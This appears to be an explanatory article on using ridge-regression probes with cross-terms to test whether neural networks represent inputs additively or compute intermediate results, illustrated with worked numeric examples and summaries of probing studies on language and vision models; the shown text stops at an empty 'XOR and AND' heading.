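# Ridge-regression probes with cross-terms as a test of compositional structure in neural networks

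## Probes, activations and the question they are asked

In machine learning, a probe is a small statistical model, usually a linear regression, that a researcher fits to the internal numbers of a trained neural network to find out what information they contain. Probing is part of interpretability, the field that studies how networks arrive at their outputs. Ridge-regression probing with cross-terms is a variant meant to test whether a network works out partial results and combines them. The researcher describes each input by a few features, fits a regression between those features and the network's internal numbers, then adds the products of the features (the cross-terms) and fits it again. A better fit with the products may suggest composition, but that inference is harder to justify than the regressions are to run.

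### Activations

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, transforms it with weights learned in training, and outputs a new list. A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The layers then transform these vectors in sequence, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) compares the intermediate vectors to the firing patterns of neurons in a brain. Anyone can record these vectors at every layer, but nobody can reliably read them the way they would read a sentence.

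An activation is the vector that a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. Each activation has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, and 4,096 in the larger Llama-2-7B. These numbers have no labels, so researchers look for meaning in weighted combinations of them, and regression is the standard way to find such combinations.

### Regression, R² and the ridge penalty

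Linear regression predicts one quantity as a weighted sum of others plus a constant, ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. To predict a vector, the researcher fits a separate weighted sum for each coordinate.

Suppose x takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and y takes the values 3, 3, 5 and 9. The least-squares line is ŷ = 2x, which predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8. The usual measure of how good this is, R², compares the errors of the regression with the errors of always guessing the mean ȳ:

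R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Each of the four predictions misses by 1, so the squared errors sum to 4. The mean of y is 5, and the squared distances from it are 4, 4, 0 and 16, which sum to 24. R² is therefore 1 − 4/24, or about 0.83, which means the line accounts for about 83% of the variance in y.

A regression's score can depend heavily on the baseline. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives a regression that scores 0.962 if one measures y from zero, but 0.126 if one measures it from its mean. A large constant part in an activation would inflate the score in the same way, so researchers subtract the mean first.

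With least squares, adding features never lowers R² on the data used for fitting, even if the features are useless. Comparing a short list of features with a longer one therefore requires held-out data, meaning data not used in the fit. R² on held-out data is negative when the regression predicts worse than the mean would. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), a study of brain recordings, uses the mean of the training data as this baseline, while *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) uses the mean of the test data. The choice should hardly change the result when there are thousands of test points drawn in the same way as the training data.

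The choice of held-out data also affects what a probe's success shows. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, imagine a regression that tells one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog by the brain activity each evokes. If it succeeds on new recordings of the same two photographs, it shows only that the two evoke different activity, which is true even in the retina. To learn whether the activity distinguishes cats from dogs in general, one has to test the regression on different cats and dogs. A neural network normally produces the same activation every time it receives the same input, so a probe has to be tested on new inputs.

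Ridge regression is least squares with an added cost on the squared size of the weights, so that it minimises

Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σwⱼ²

where the number λ sets how heavy the cost is. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, traces the method to a 1970 paper by Hoerl and Kennard. It helps when features nearly duplicate one another or when there are more weights than data points, two conditions under which ordinary least squares becomes unstable or has no single solution. The constant b usually escapes the penalty, and researchers commonly choose λ by trying several values on held-out data. The penalty shrinks some weights more than others, which has consequences for cross-terms in particular.

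### Two directions of regression

A decoding probe predicts a feature from a network's activations, while an encoding regression predicts the activations from a set of features. Both names come from neuroscience. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies them to artificial networks and notes that they have little to do with the "encoders" and "decoders" of machine learning.

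Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) give a clear example of decoding in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. For each input, they calculated the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the three states, then fitted a linear regression from the network's 64-number activation to those probabilities. The ideal probabilities form a fractal pattern when plotted, and the regression recovered it, even when fitted on 20% of the data and tested on the other 80%. When they shuffled the pairing of inputs and probabilities, every prediction fell at the centre of the plot, so the pattern did not come from the flexibility of the regression.

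Success in one direction does not imply success in the other. For example, a feature x might be either +1 or −1, and an activation might have only two numbers. The first number equals x, and the second is +3 or −3 for reasons unrelated to x.

| Input | Feature x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | (1, 3) |
| 2 | +1 | (1, −3) |
| 3 | −1 | (−1, 3) |
| 4 | −1 | (−1, −3) |

A decoding probe puts all its weight on the first number and predicts x without error, so its R² is 1. The encoding regression gets the first number right and can do nothing about the second, for which its best guess is always zero. Its squared errors add up to 36, against a total of 40 for both numbers together, so its R² is 0.10. The feature is perfectly readable and accounts for a tenth of what is there. (Averaging the R² of the two coordinates, as some researchers do, would give 0.5, so it pays to check which figure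 a study reports.)

Trained networks show gaps of this size. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes networks that learned to predict the next step of a random walker on a grid. Three numbers determine the probabilities of that step. In recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, a decoding probe recovered these numbers with an R² of about 0.99 when the grid had obstacles. The encoding regression, from the same three numbers to the activations, had an R² of 0.13. The walker's detailed path cannot explain this low value, because the researchers had first averaged the activations over all paths that reach the same place at the same time.

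In transformers trained on the same walks, by contrast, three features accounted for 0.86 to 0.99 of the variance in the activations just after the attention step, which moves information between positions. The features were the walker's average displacement along each axis and the logarithm of the elapsed time. These figures were measured on the data used for fitting.

Munigety had GPT-2 small complete sentences with the correct one of two names, and used a second, specially trained network to split the model's activations into features. Fifteen of the features responded to particular names and together explained 31% of the variance, while the full set explained 99.7%.

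The weights also differ between the two directions. In *The right tool for the right question*, Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup (2017) worked through an invented brain in which the brightness of an image affects four measured quantities, with true effects of 1, −2, 1 and 2. Encoding regressions return exactly these numbers. A decoding regression on all four quantities returns weights of 1/2, 0, 0 and 0, because the first quantity already contains all the information the others could add. If the researcher does not measure the first, the remaining weights become −1/7, −1/7 and 1/7, and the third quantity, which rises with brightness, appears to fall with it. The regressions return these weights even with unlimited data and a correct model.

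Encoding regressions gave the correct answer in that example because the experimenter set the brightness. They failed in a companion example that tried to find which brain activity caused a person's performance on a task. Researchers also control the inputs to a neural network, so encoding is the natural direction for asking how activations depend on them. It also follows the network's own computation, which runs from input to activation.

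### Part-results or some other route

Many tasks have an obvious intermediate step. For example, one task in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) takes three numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃. The first step multiplies x₁ by x₂, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. The second step multiplies that result by x₃ and again adds 1 and keeps the remainder. In general, such an algorithm computes an intermediate variable z = f(x) and then an answer g(z). A network that gives correct answers might do the same, or it might have memorised many cases or rely on regularities that link inputs to answers without passing through z. The question is whether the network computes part-results and combines them or reaches the answer some other way.

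In that study, a three-layer transformer held the first result in readable form before it gave its answer. Large language models seem messier. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, they mix step-by-step computation with parallel shortcuts and sometimes reach a correct answer despite an internal mistake in an early step.

People who evaluate AI systems want to know whether a system combines part-results, because one that does may handle combinations it never met in training. A system that relies on shortcuts can score just as well on a familiar test and then fail without warning. When a model writes out its reasoning, evaluators also want to know whether the network carried out the steps listed.

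Test scores will not settle the question. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) studied Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same block of layers up to four times so that the extra passes might serve as hidden reasoning steps. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 6.5% after one pass to 23% after four. But nearly all of the gain came with the second pass, which also improved its results on tests without arithmetic.

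A successful decoding probe will not settle it either. Merin made sets of ten prompts, identical except for one digit, and looked at the activation at the end of the prompt. A probe that worked on the differences within each set identified the digit 79 to 88% of the time on average in three models, where guessing would give 10%. An ordinary probe, which takes one prompt at a time, did so only 12 to 27% of the time, so a digit can be present in the activation and still be hard to decode. In Ouro-1.4B, the first kind of probe could even identify a colour word from an irrelevant sentence 99 to 100% of the time. If traces of all the inputs reach the end of the prompt, a probe that decodes the sum a + b there may be decoding a and b and adding them itself, since it takes weighted sums.

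A linear probe generally cannot compute a × b from separate representations of a and b, because it only takes weighted sums. This is why cross-terms are added. Similarly, when the regression predicts activations from features, if an activation contains only separate copies of a and b and the features fully describe each, products of those features explain no additional variance.

### The test in outline

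1. Choose the features. These are the quantities that a composing algorithm would start from, such as the numbers in an arithmetic problem. Record the activations at one layer and position for many different inputs.
2. Form the products of the features, in pairs or in larger groups. Each product is a cross-term.
3. Fit two ridge regressions to the activations, one on the features alone and one on the features with their cross-terms. Each of these sets is a feature family. (In the decoding direction, the researcher would instead try to predict the product from the activations.)
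4. Compare R² on held-out inputs. The rise from the smaller family to the larger is the R² gain, and how much it means depends on the choice of families and on suitable controls.
5. Interpret the gain. It shows that the activations contain something that no weighted sum of the chosen features reproduces. That the network computed this something on the way to its answer, and then used it, is a separate claim.

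A small R² gain from adding products of the inputs to a regression does not show that those products are unimportant. Suppose three inputs are each +1 or −1, with all eight combinations equally common, and the activation consists of the four numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₁x₂. These numbers have equal variance and are uncorrelated. With a negligible ridge penalty, the inputs alone give an R² of 0.75, and adding their products raises it to 1, a gain of 0.25. If the fourth number is scaled down to a tenth of its size, a decoding probe can still recover the product perfectly, and later layers could still depend on it completely. But its share of the variance falls to 0.01 out of 3.01, and the gain falls to about 0.003.

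The procedure combines ridge regression, the statistical analysis of interactions, and probing. All three are in current use, but the combination seems to have no single founding paper. The brain study mentioned above fits ridge regressions from sets of features to recorded activity and scores them by held-out R². It uses a separate penalty for small feature sets because a common penalty can put them at a disadvantage. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* compares linear probes with quadratic ones that add every product of two coordinates, fits both by ridge, and reports R² on test data. These are products of the network's activations rather than of the input features, though one of the prediction targets is itself the product of two factors. Perhaps the closest relative is *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026), which uses averaging instead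 of regression. It takes a language model's activations for all combinations of three variables and splits each one into a mean, a part for each variable alone, and interaction terms for what is left over.

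## Two meanings of compositional structure

Researchers call a neural network compositional in two senses. In the additive sense, the vector for a whole is the sum of the vectors for its parts, so the activation for a red square is a vector for "red" plus a vector for "square". In the computational sense, the network computes an intermediate variable z = f(x) and then derives its answer g(z) from it. Cross-terms do not improve an encoding regression when the representation is additive, but they usually help at some layer when the network computes intermediate variables, because most ways of combining two inputs are not sums.

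The same regression results can therefore support opposite conclusions. Suppose two networks give these scores at the same layer:

| Network | R², features alone | R², with cross-terms | Additive reading | Computational reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.94 | Compositional | No sign of combination |
| B | 0.55 | 0.94 | Mostly not compositional | Possible combination |

Both readings are valid under their own definitions, so a study that reports an R² gain has to state which sense it is testing, preferably before running the regression. It also has to name the layer, because a network could represent two inputs as separate, additive parts in early layers and combine them in later ones.

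### When the parts add up

Each concept, such as colour, takes one of several values, and in the additive sense each value has its own vector. A representation is additive, or "linearly factored" in much of the literature, if the activation for every combination is exactly the sum of the vectors for its values. With ten colours and ten shapes, twenty vectors then give the activations for all hundred combinations. The matching feature family has one indicator, a feature that is 1 or 0, for each colour and each shape, and its R² is 1 when the representation is additive.

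A small example shows why this matters for combinations that a network has never met. Suppose an activation has three numbers:

| Image | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Blue square | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Blue circle | −2 | −1 | 1 |

The first number depends only on colour and the second only on shape. If the activation contained only these two numbers, one could predict the blue circle's activation from the other three images, since red circle plus blue square minus red square gives the correct value, (−2, −1). The third number depends on the pairing of colour and shape. When it is included, the indicators reach an R² of only 5/6 (0.83), and the same calculation predicts −3 for the blue circle's third number, whose true value is 1.

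The third number can also cause errors in a classifier. Suppose a researcher trains a linear classifier to tell squares from circles, using only the first three images and choosing the weights that separate the two groups by the widest margin. The weights are in the proportions −2, 5 and 4. Both squares score 5 and the red circle scores −13, so the dividing line is halfway between, at −4. The blue circle, which was left out of training, scores 3, so the classifier labels it a square. A probe trained on all four images can still identify the shape perfectly from the second number, so decodability doesn't guarantee that a classifier will classify a new combination correctly.

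Something similar happens in trained networks. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained an image-recognition network from scratch to label two concepts in each picture, such as the colour and identity of a digit, while withholding some combinations. When each concept had three values and training included two of the three possible pairings for each value, the network was nearly perfect on familiar combinations, but its accuracy at recognising digits dropped by about 78% on new ones. In a related setting, accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80% with four times as many pictures of the same combinations.

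Training the network on more combinations worked much better. The researchers varied the share of combinations in training and measured how well linear probes decoded the concepts, how much variance the additive reconstruction explained, and how accurate the network was on unseen combinations.

| Share of combinations in training | Decoding accuracy | Additive R² | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
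|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Low | At chance |
| 25–75% | 100% | Rising | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | 100% | Above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle range the concepts are fully decodable, but the representation is not yet strongly additive and the network still makes many mistakes. These results alone do not show that additivity causes the improvement, since a more varied training set could produce both. But Uselis and colleagues also proved that in the ideal case, where the representation is exactly additive and its value vectors are as independent as possible, a linear classifier trained on two combinations per value will get all the others right. With ten values per concept, it would learn from 20 combinations and generalise to the other 80. As in the blue-circle calculation, differences between familiar combinations reveal the differences between values.

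The R² of a probe without cross-terms can be low because colour and shape interact, or because pictures of the same combination differ in position or background, since the score adds up errors over individual pictures. Adding cross-terms, with an indicator for each combination, would separate these causes. The indicators would capture the interaction, and any remaining variance would lie within combinations.

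Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that, under some strict conditions, a network must be additive to generalise. They consider concepts with two values each and linear classifiers trained by a standard method on top of a fixed representation. The classifiers must be right about every combination and give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set they learned from. A permitted set might contain just over half of all combinations, or one starting combination and every variant that changes a single concept. Under these conditions, the representation must be additive, and the directions for different concepts must be perpendicular.

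The proof depends heavily on the requirement that the probabilities be identical, which the researchers themselves call an idealisation. A network could classify every combination correctly without meeting that requirement. The result also applies only to the activations that go into the final linear classifier, so earlier layers may contain any number of interactions.

Large pretrained vision models meet the conditions only in part. Across three datasets, sums of value vectors explained 40 to 60% of the variance in their activations, compared with 12 to 42% in a network with random weights. Models with higher scores were also more accurate on unseen combinations. (These figures are not comparable with the 0.8 in the earlier study, because the researchers first discarded directions that the probes did not use and rescaled the rest to equal variance.)

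The random-weight figures show that an untrained network can already be partly additive, so a score needs to be compared with an untrained baseline. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows the same thing in a simulation with two input numbers. In a wide enough random network, a decoding probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, while an encoding regression on them reached an R² of about 0.2. After the network was trained to output the two numbers, the encoding R² was 0.78, or 0.99 if training also penalised large weights. Decoding from the trained network was perfect with and without the penalty.

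### Compound words

Language offers a less tidy test of additivity. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, took 8,956 English compounds such as "bookstore" and collected embeddings, the vectors that certain language models output for a piece of text. Each compound had one embedding for the whole word and one for each part. The researchers then tried six ways of predicting the whole from the parts:

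- adding the two vectors
- adding them with adjustable weights
- multiplying them number by number
- "dilation", which stretches one vector in the direction of the other
- ridge regression on both vectors
- a small neural network

They scored each prediction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Weighted addition and dilation came within 0.002 of plain addition in every model. The other results were:

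| Embedding model | Addition | Ridge regression | Small neural network | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.865 | −0.038 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.854 | −0.042 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.673 | 0.001 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.932 | −0.610 |

Ridge regression did best, though it tied with the neural network on BERT, an older language model. It is still additive here because it applies one set of weights to the first word and another to the second, then adds the results. Some of its lead over plain addition may come from having thousands of adjustable weights for each number it predicts.

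Nagar and colleagues tested the products of the two word vectors alone, so the failure of multiplication does not show that cross-terms are useless. A cross-term test would include the products alongside the two word vectors and check whether the fit improved. The neural network could have used interactions, but it did no better than ridge regression. It could also have imitated a linear method, so its lower scores on three of the models suggest that it was poorly fitted and are weak evidence about whether interactions exist.

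Cosine similarity scores also need a baseline. BERT scores 0.891 for addition, the highest of the four models, but its representations of unrelated compounds are also very similar to one another. Nagar and colleagues therefore compared the scores with those of random pairs, using a measure that is 0 when two distributions coincide and 1 when they are completely separate. For addition, this measure was 0.29 in BERT and at least 0.82 in the other three models, so they judged BERT to be by far the least compositional.

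They also tested 10,000 invented compounds, such as "zoodough", and the results barely changed. With Mistral's embeddings, ridge regression scored 0.925 on invented words and 0.914 on real ones. The researchers conclude that compositionality comes from the models' architecture and not from their training. These data alone don't justify that conclusion, since a model that had learned a general way to combine words would do equally well on "zoodough". An untrained model would be a better test.

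### Cross-terms and new combinations

An additive representation helps with new combinations, but many representations also contain cross-terms. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) worked out what a model can do with such representations. Their theory covers kernel models, in which the representation stays fixed and training adjusts only a linear readout. The model's output for a new input depends on how similar that input's representation is to that of each training input.

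They call a representation "compositionally structured" if the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For example, a red circle must be as similar to a red square as to a blue circle. Neither this condition nor additivity implies the other. In the colour-and-shape table above, the first two numbers are additive, yet they make two images of the same colour more similar than two images of the same shape. A representation can also meet the condition and still contain cross-terms. Even an untrained network can meet it. If the inputs to a network with random weights meet the condition, so do its activations, at least in the limit of infinitely wide layers, because the similarity of two activations in such a network depends only on the similarity of the two inputs.

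The main theorem is that the output of such a model is always a sum of values, one for each component or combination of components that occurred in training. The researchers call this conjunction-wise additivity. For an input with two components from the training set, the output is

f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

where z₁ and z₂ are the components. The last term lets the model fit any training set, however irregular. But for a pair that never occurred in training the last term is missing, and the output is just f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂). The cross-term is no help with a new pair.

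The model therefore cannot solve some tasks. Suppose items A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model has to judge whether two items belong together. If the four pairs below are all new, each pair's score is a sum of one value per item, so the scores for (A, C) and (D, F) must have the same total as those for (A, F) and (D, C). The correct answer is yes for the first two pairs and no for the other two, so the model cannot get all four right.

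Cross-terms can help when there are three components. In one task, a context signal determines which of two features matters. The test combinations are new, but each pairing of context and feature appeared in training, so the model can add up the values it learned for those pairs. Whether it does so depends on the representation and the training set. In the hardest version, the context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers, and many models relied on this shortcut and failed the test.

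Cross-terms can even do harm when a task is purely additive. Lippl and Stachenfeld had models add two hidden values between −4 and 4, training them on all pairs in which at least one value came from a chosen set. For new pairs, the model's answer is the true sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where p is the size of the chosen set and S is the share of the representation that each single component takes up. The cross-term takes up the remaining 1 − 2S. If S is 0.4 and the chosen set contains only zero, m is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so the model answers 4 when it should answer 6. Training spreads the weights over everything available, including the cross-term, whose contribution then goes missing on a new pair. With three values in the chosen set, m rises to about 0.86.

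Deep networks trained in the ordinary way behaved in much the same way. On pairs of handwritten digits, their answers for new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor. Moving the two digits closer together increased the share of the cross-term in a middle layer and made the shrinkage worse. A conjunction-wise additive function fitted to the networks' responses also predicted them very well. This fit is closely related to the cross-term regression, but it uses outputs instead of activations. However, the tasks were ones that such a function can solve, so the result does not show that deep networks are limited to functions of this kind.

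### Results computed on the way

Every layered network computes its answer in stages, so one can always write it as g(f(x)) by calling the first few layers f. Calling a network compositional in the computational sense is therefore informative only if the researcher names the intermediate quantity z in advance, such as the author of a book or the sum of two digits. The claim is then that the network computes z and uses it to reach the answer.

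This sense is only loosely related to cross-terms. A network that computes (a + b)² might first find z = a + b, which contains no interaction, and then square it to get a² + 2ab + b². Cross-terms would improve the probe's fit at the layer that holds the answer but not at the layer that holds z. If a network computed 2(a + b) in two steps, cross-terms would not improve the fit at any layer.

If a task has only one input feature, there are no cross-terms to add, and researchers have to look for z directly. Khandelwal and Pavlick's *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) did this with 18 two-step tasks. In one, the model receives a book's title and has to give the author's birth year. In another, it receives an English word and has to give the Spanish word for its opposite. Each prompt contained ten worked examples but no description of the task.

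Models often got both steps right separately but failed to combine them. Llama 3 (3B), a small language model, failed on 20 to 100% of the cases where it got both steps right, depending on the task. On four selected tasks, the failure rate was 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model, 39% in the largest, and 18% in o4-mini, which can write out its reasoning before it answers.

The researchers used the logit lens to find out how the 3B model reached its correct answers. This method applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer, which produces a ranking of possible next tokens. If z ranks first it scores 1, if second 1/2, if third 1/3, and so on. The highest score at any layer measured how strongly z appeared on the way to the answer.

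In the Spanish task, the English opposite appeared clearly before its translation did. When the model gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name hardly appeared. Of all examples, 82% scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, which suggests two routes, a compositional one that passes through z and a direct one that does not. The route was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (squared correlation r² = 0.22).

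A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because the logit lens detects z only in a form that the output step can decode, and the director's name might be present in another form. Even when the score is high, the model might represent z without using it.

Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore also ran an intervention. They took an activation from a run in which the model was finding the German for one word's opposite, and inserted it into a run in which the model was finding the Spanish for another word's opposite. On average, the score of the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95, while the score of the Spanish for the first word's opposite rose by 0.20. Neither run alone would have produced the Spanish for the first word's opposite, so the inserted activation must have carried some information about that opposite. But the rise was small, and the score of the first word's German answer rose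 by a similar amount, 0.24. Between two of the arithmetic tasks, the insertion mostly carried over the finished answer.

The best predictor of the route was the geometry of the model's vocabulary. For each task, the researchers looked for a single vector that could be added to the input's embedding to give the vector the model uses to output the answer. The better this worked, the less z appeared during the computation (r² = 0.65 over the 12 tasks with enough correct answers). Four other models gave similar results. When the researchers replaced the logit lens with another decoding method, r² fell to 0.30.

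In this finding, the two senses of "compositional" conflict. The model seems to skip the intermediate step in tasks where the relationship is additive, meaning that adding one vector for the task to one vector for the input gives the answer.

### Three test cases

Three simple networks show how much the definitions can differ. Each receives two digits, a and b, from 0 to 9, and all 100 pairs are equally common. The smaller feature family has an indicator for each value of a and each value of b. The larger one has an indicator for every pair, so it is saturated, meaning that no function of the two digits can fit better. The R² values are for all 100 pairs, with a negligible ridge penalty.

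| Network | Additive sense | Computational sense | R², single digits | R², pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | No | 0.18 | 1 |
| Two independent votes | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| Shared sub-circuit | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |

The lookup-table network has 100 units, one for each pair of digits. A unit is 1 when its pair appears and 0 otherwise, and the output layer stores an answer for each unit. The mean-centered activations vary equally in 99 independent directions. The single-digit indicators account for 18 of them, which gives an R² of 18/99, or about 0.18. Cross-terms raise it to 1, a gain of about 0.82, even though the network never computes a part-result. It also has no answer for a pair it has not stored.

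The gain depends heavily on which cross-terms the regression includes. If a and b enter the regression as plain numbers and the only cross-term is a × b, the gain is 1/99, or about 0.01. The lookup table also meets Lippl and Stachenfeld's definition of compositional structure, because any two different pairs are equally dissimilar. They proved that random networks with ReLU units, a common type, approach this equal dissimilarity as they become very deep.

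Lookup and composition are compatible, though. A network might look up a book's author in one table and that author's birth year in another. That would be composition in the computational sense, with memorised facts at both steps.

In a network with **two independent votes**, one group of units responds only to a and another only to b. Each group produces a number, its vote, and the output is the sum of the two. The representation is perfectly additive, so adding cross-terms doesn't improve the probe's fit, and no quantity before the output depends on both digits. But if each vote is 0 or 1 and a further step accepts the input only when the sum is 2, the decision is the product of the votes, and a cross-term appears at the output. A researcher who had named the sum of the votes as z could also fairly call this network compositional in the computational sense.

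In a network with a shared sub-circuit, ten units represent the last digit of a + b. One task uses these units to double that digit, and another uses them to report whether it is even. Knowing only a or only b leaves every last digit equally likely, so indicators for the single digits give an R² of 0 when predicting the units. Indicators for each pair (a, b) explain all of the variance.

Adding cross-terms yields a similar gain for the sub-circuit and the lookup table. A regression on z itself, using ten indicators for the last digit of a + b, distinguishes them. It gives an R² of 1 for the sub-circuit, because pairs with the same last digit, such as 3 + 4 and 9 + 8, produce the same activation. For the lookup table, the R² is only 9/99, or about 0.09, because every pair has its own activation.

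Even this regression cannot establish that the two tasks share a sub-circuit, because a network with a separate copy for each task would give the same R² in both. To distinguish shared from separate sub-circuits, a researcher would have to disable or alter one set of units and see whether performance gets worse on both tasks.

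## Product features and what they measure

A cross-term, which is a product of features, is easily confused with an interaction, which is the part of a quantity that no sum of functions of the single features can reproduce. Suppose a and b each take the value 1 or 3, all four combinations are equally common, and one unit of a network outputs a × b. A regression on a and b without their product reaches an R² of 8/9, so a ninth of the product's variance is interaction. That share depends on how often each value of the features occurs, and can range from almost none of the variance to all of it.

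### Binary, categorical and continuous features

The meaning of a cross-term between two binary features depends on how the features are coded. If 1 means present and 0 means absent, the product is 1 only when both features are present, so it is a logical AND. If +1 means present and −1 means absent, the product is +1 when the features agree and −1 when they differ.

For categorical features, multiplying the indicators for "red" and "square" gives an indicator for red squares. Ten colours and ten shapes give 100 such products, which form a saturated family.

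Researchers sometimes look for a more compact form, since 100 products need 100 sets of weights. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* presents one for a model trained on the board game Othello, whose activations represent the state of each square. The probe learns one set of vectors for the squares, another for the colours, and a matrix that combines a square's vector with a colour's vector. Together, these reproduce the separate linear probes for the board.

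With continuous features, a × b captures only one form of interaction. For example, suppose a and b each take the values −1, 0 and 1, with all nine combinations equally common, and a unit outputs a²b. The single features give an R² of 2/3. Adding a × b does not increase R², because a × b is uncorrelated with a²b. R² reaches 1 only when the regression includes a²b itself.

One remedy is to divide each continuous feature into bins and treat the bins as categories. Another is to use products of polynomials. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) multiply Legendre polynomials, a standard series of increasing degree. They prove that, with suitable weighting, these products can represent any function of finite variance if the inputs lie in a bounded range and no region of it is too rare. The full series is infinite, so in practice one has to stop at some degree.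 On the datasets they tried, single features and pairs often captured most of the variance in a model's output, but the data were ordinary tables, not activations.

### Splitting a function into main effects and interactions

The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) splits any function of several inputs into main effects and interactions. It goes back to a 1948 paper by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. For two inputs,

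f(a, b) = f₀ + f_a(a) + f_b(b) + f_ab(a, b)

and the parts are simple averages:

- f₀ is the mean of f over all inputs.
- f_a(a) is the mean of f over b, with a held fixed, minus f₀.
- f_b(b) is the mean of f over a, with b held fixed, minus f₀.
- f_ab(a, b) is whatever remains of f.

The unit that outputs a × b has a mean of 4. It averages 2 when a is 1 and 6 when a is 3, so the main effect of a is −2 or +2. The same holds for b.

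| a | b | f = a × b | f₀ | f_a | f_b | f_ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The variance of f is 9. Each main effect contributes 4 and the interaction contributes 1, so their shares are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. The interaction is (a − 2)(b − 2), the product of the features after subtracting their means. Similarly, if a unit's activation were the exact product of two digits from 0 to 9, the digits' main effects would account for 83% of its variance.

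With three inputs there are eight parts:

f(a, b, c) = f₀ + f_a + f_b + f_c + f_ab + f_ac + f_bc + f_abc

Write E[f | a, b] for the average of f over c while a and b stay fixed. Then

f_ab = E[f | a, b] − f₀ − f_a − f_b

with similar formulas for the other two pairs, and f_abc is f minus the other seven parts. For an activation, one applies the formulas to each number in the vector, as *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* does with the Llama models.

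The variances add up because the parts are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different parts averages to zero. This follows from how the averages work. Every part except f₀ averages to zero over any one of its own variables, since the definition has already removed whatever would survive. Now take the product of f_a and f_ab, and average over b first. The main effect f_a doesn't depend on b, so it stays put while f_ab averages to zero. Any two different parts can be handled in this way, because at least one of them contains a variable that the other lacks. When one squares the sum of the parts to get the variance, all the products between different parts drop out:

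Var(f) = Var(f_a) + Var(f_b) + Var(f_ab)

With a negligible ridge penalty and plentiful data, the smaller feature family's R² is the share of variance due to main effects, provided the family has an indicator for every value of each feature. If the larger family is saturated, the gain in R² is the share due to interactions.

The argument averages over one variable at a time, which is valid only if the inputs vary independently. Running every combination of values equally often makes them independent. Features of natural text rarely are, and removing a few combinations from a full grid usually breaks independence too.

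*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) shows how the averaging formulas can fail when inputs are correlated. In its example, a and b are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and f is a weighted sum of them, so f has no interaction. If both weights are 1 and ρ is 0.5, the formulas give main effects of 1.5a and 1.5b, because each input partly predicts the other. The interaction term then has to be −0.5a − 0.5b for the parts to sum to f. The variances of the three parts are 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which add up to 5.25, while the variance of f is only 3.

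A better definition for dependent inputs, which Ferrere and colleagues call hierarchical orthogonality, requires each part to be orthogonal to every function of only some of its variables. In the example, it gives main effects of a and b and no interaction, which is the right answer. But the two main effects are still correlated. Each has a variance of 1, and the remaining 1 of the total variance comes from their covariance, which doesn't belong to either feature alone.

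The cross-term regression still works fairly well when a and b are dependent. A regression on a and b fits their sum perfectly however correlated they are, so the products add nothing. The method can therefore still measure how much the products improve on a complete set of single-feature terms, but it can't determine how much of the fit from those terms is due to a and how much to b.

### XOR and AND

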